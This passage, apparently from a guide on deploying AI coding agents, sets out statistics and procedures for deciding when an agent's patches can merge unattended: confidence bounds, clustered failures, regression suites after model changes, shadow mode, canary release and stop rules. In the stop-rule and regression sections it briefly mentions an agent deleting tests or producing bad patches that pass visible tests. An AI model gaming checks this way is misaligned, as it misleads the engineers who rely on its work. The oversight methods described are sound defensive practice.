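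If the reviewers find nothing in *n* patches, the true rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of *x*, the chance of *n* clean patches in a row is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the trial leaves plausible is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *x*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *x* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful patches is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 patches, none of them harmful. If any harmful patches turn up, the number required rises. The estimate comes from dividing 3 by the target rate, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm.

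| Harmful patches found | 95% upper limit | Patches needed for 1 in 1,000 | Patches needed for payments (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 | 5,200 |

Meeting the 15% target for documentation takes only 19 clean patches. A team whose agent writes 20 patches a week would need more than two years to meet the target for payments, and would probably have changed the model several times by then. Large companies can gather the evidence much faster. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta's RACER agent was landing about 3,000 diffs a week.

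A trial also needs a clear definition of harm. At Meta, 59% of RACER's changes landed without human revisions, but the other 41% were not necessarily harmful, since a reviewer may have asked only for a better variable name. Before the trial, the shop should decide which reasons for changing a patch count as harm, and then record the reason each time a patch needs changes.

### Patches that fail together

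The 3/*n* rule assumes that each patch succeeds or fails independently of the others. Patches from one recipe may not be independent, because a single misreading can make them all fail.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they question many pupils from one school. They divide the sample size by a number called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula:

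Design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of patches per recipe. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if patches from one recipe are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With 50 patches per recipe and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 49 = 10.8. So 3,000 patches carry about as much information as 280 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

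The 3,000 patches came from 60 recipes, and generating more from the same recipes would barely help because the effective sample cannot exceed 60 / 0.2, or 300. Adding recipes would help much more. With five patches per recipe, the design effect is only 1.8, so 5,400 patches from 1,080 recipes would be worth 3,000 independent ones.

This is an approximation, because the design effect corrects the spread of an average and isn't exact for trials with no failures. The value of *ρ* is also a guess, because a team can't estimate how strongly failures cluster from a trial that had none, so it should try several values.

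*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) develops a stricter method for safety-critical software. It starts from an assessor's doubts about whether the tests are independent and finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those doubts and the test results. In its example, a nuclear plant's protection system, assuming independence could make the assessment "extremely optimistic". A system whose failure rate is too high can still run for a long time without failing if its failures come in bursts and the tests fall between them.

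A second paper by the same researchers, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that a perfect record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. Scattered failures are evidence that failures don't come in bursts, whereas a perfect record is compatible with a burst still to come. The researchers also found that testing is futile unless the assessor has enough confidence in the system beforehand, since a growing run of successes can eventually lower confidence by making it look more likely that test outcomes depend on one another. A patching team therefore has good reason to gather evidence from old faults before it starts counting live patches.

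Running the agent repeatedly on one task is an extreme case of clustering. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if everyone in a cluster is identical, measuring more than one person adds nothing. If the shop reruns 100 formatting faults 30 times each, it will have 3,000 results but no information about version conflicts. Reruns give a better estimate of how reliably the agent fixes those 100 faults, which is what pass^k measures, but not of how it will handle a new one. The trial needs a varied set of faults, in roughly the proportions the agent will meet in live use.

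### When evidence expires

A track record is evidence only about the system that produced it. Replacing the model, rewriting the prompt, adding a tool or moving the code to a new framework can change the failure rate, and the team may not know that anything has changed.

Anthropic has documented two periods in which its own updates or faults made Claude worse at coding or more erratic. The first was in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in Claude's serving infrastructure, which users at first mistook for normal variation. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

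The second period, in spring 2026, is closer to what a patching team has to worry about, because the changes were in the coding agent and its settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it on every later turn | 26 March | 10 April |
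| A line in the system prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April |

The second change made the agent forgetful and repetitive because it lost track of why it had made earlier edits. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. When Anthropic later gave its AI reviewer the pull requests and all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

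The third change had gone through several weeks of testing with no sign of harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it also plans waiting periods and gradual release.

Version pinning, or fixing the exact version of each component, gives partial protection. The shop can pin the model, the scaffold, the prompt, the tools and the sandbox image. It can also set options such as reasoning effort explicitly, which would probably have avoided the March change to the default effort. The model behind Anthropic's programming interface was unaffected in 2026, so teams that ran it in their own scaffolds escaped all three changes. But pinning would not have helped in 2025, when the faults were on the vendor's servers. Pinning also delays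 security fixes, and vendors eventually retire old models.

The shop therefore also needs a regression suite, a fixed set of past faults that it reruns after every known change and on a regular schedule to catch unannounced ones. Comparing two versions on the same tasks removes the differences between tasks and leaves only the noise between runs, which repeated runs reduce. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating beforehand how many runs it takes to detect a change of a given size. In their data, one pass through 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two single passes has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and a three-point drop could easily be chance. With ten passes of each version, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.7 points, and a three-point drop is unlikely to be chance.

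The suite should count bad patches that pass the visible tests, because an agent can start producing more of them while its resolve rate stays the same. The pipeline's filters also need retesting when the coding model changes, because they may misjudge the new model's patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an evaluation of nine patch checkers on 1,988 plausible patches from a different repair tool, only 83 of them correct. Checkers that judged patches by similarity or had learned from examples became less accurate, and those that ran the code sometimes rejected correct patches when the edits were complex.

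After a major change, the shop should start a new count. A rolling window, such as RADAR's 60 days, does not do this by itself. A small change, such as a corrected typo in the prompt, may need only a clean pass through the regression suite. Deciding which changes are major is a matter of judgement.

### Qualifying an agent in stages

A team can collect the evidence in stages, each exposing customers to slightly more risk than the last. The thresholds below are examples for one type of fault at the shop.

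| Stage | Who reads the patches | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past faults | Engineers, after the trial | Bad patches that pass the visible tests | At most 3 in 300, and no forbidden edits |
| Shadow mode | A reviewer, before each merge | Harmful faults in patches the pipeline would have merged | 95% upper limit below *R* / *L* |
| Review after merging | A reviewer, within one working day | Harmful faults found after the merge, and time taken to undo them | The same limit for both live stages together, and every practice rollback succeeds |
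| Narrow unattended use | A reviewer reads a random quarter | Faults in the sample, rollbacks and incidents | One harmful patch sends that type of fault back to shadow mode |

The limit *R* / *L* follows from the inequality, although *L* and *R* are estimates. The 300 past faults, the 95% confidence level, the one-day deadline and the sample of a quarter are judgements. A team should write them down before it sees any results.

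In a **replay** test, the agent works on past build failures with the later tests hidden, and engineers read every patch that passes the visible ones. Where possible, the faults should be newer than the model's training data, so that it can't have memorised the fixes. If three of 300 patches are bad, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%, far above the payments target. Replay is therefore a cheap way to rule out poor agents, but it can't provide enough evidence to approve one for high-stakes work.

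**Shadow mode.** The agent now responds to live failures. The pipeline records whether it would have merged each patch, but a person still decides. Reviewers shouldn't see the pipeline's verdict, which could sway them much as the labels did in the experiment by Iannone and colleagues. To check that reviewers are reading carefully, the organization can add a few patches with known faults, provided the team consents and the pipeline blocks those patches from merging. If reviewers catch only two out of ten, their finding no faults in the agent's patches is weak evidence that those patches are sound.

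**Review after merging** tests the systems for detecting and undoing a bad patch, which shadow mode never uses. A team that has never rolled back an agent's patch doesn't know whether it can, which is a reason not to skip this stage even though it takes as much reviewing time as before.

In the narrow unattended stage, only the types of fault that passed the earlier stages are patched without review, and everything else still goes to a person. Suppose the shop merges 20 patches a week and a reviewer reads five of them at random. If the rate of bad patches jumps to 10%, the sample has a 41% chance of including at least one bad patch within a week and an 88% chance within four. The sample is meant for detecting serious failures and is far too small to confirm a rate of 0.12%.

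A daily cap on unattended patches limits the damage from a bad model update. Every patch after the update could be wrong, so the worst case is roughly the cap multiplied by the number of days before anyone notices. With a cap of four and a week's delay, that is 28 bad patches. A team can choose its cap by deciding how many bad patches it could manage to find and undo.

### Canary release, rollback and the stop rule

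A canary release gives a new version to a small group of users first. Software compares their results with everyone else's and automatically rolls back the release if the new version does clearly worse.

Suppose 1% of the shop's checkouts normally fail and the canary group places 1,000 orders. About ten will normally fail, and the number will usually stay below 20, so the shop could set the rollback to trigger at 20. A patch that raises the failure rate to 3% would result in about 30 failures and almost certainly trigger the rollback, but a patch that raises it to 1.2% would result in about 12 and look normal. A lower trigger would catch smaller faults but cause more false alarms. Each agent patch should have its own canary period if possible, so that the shop can tell which change caused a problem.

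Canary release can partly replace evidence, because it lowers *L*. Suppose it cuts the loss from a harmful payments change from $50,000 to $1,000, but only for the half of faults that affect a metric the shop monitors. The average loss falls to $25,500, and the shop needs about 1,300 clean patches instead of 2,500. If the canary could detect every fault, 50 clean patches would be enough. Faults that no metric shows, such as a wrong delivery charge, account for nearly all the remaining loss, so a new check on the amounts charged might be worth more than another thousand clean patches.

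Rollback restores only the code, so a team should not automatically merge patches that alter stored data or send anything outside the company unless it has a tested way to reverse their effects.

A stop rule defines in advance which events will end unattended merging. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR includes controls for pausing automation in any use that triggers a safety incident. At the shop, one harmful patch would suspend unattended merging for that type of fault, and one forbidden edit, such as deleting a test, would suspend the agent entirely. The earlier table supports suspending after a single harmful patch. If the payments agent qualified on 2,500 clean patches and the next one is harmful, the upper limit rises from 0.12% to 0.19%, so the agent no longer meets the standard it passed.

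The shop then has to decide whether to continue the old count or start again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the past successes, and to assume that the fix changed nothing, than to start again. One reason is that an agent allowed unlimited fresh starts will eventually pass by luck. If its true failure rate is exactly at the payments limit, it has a 5% chance of producing 2,500 clean patches in a row, and a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

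For payments, though, the stricter rule depends on when the failure occurs. After a failure at patch 100, continuing the count requires about 3,900 more patches, while starting again requires 2,500. After a failure at patch 2,400, continuing requires only about 1,600. The shop can apply whichever rule requires more patches. If the repair involved a new model, the shop has to start again because the earlier successes came from a different agent, but it should keep the failure on record and add the fault to the regression suite.
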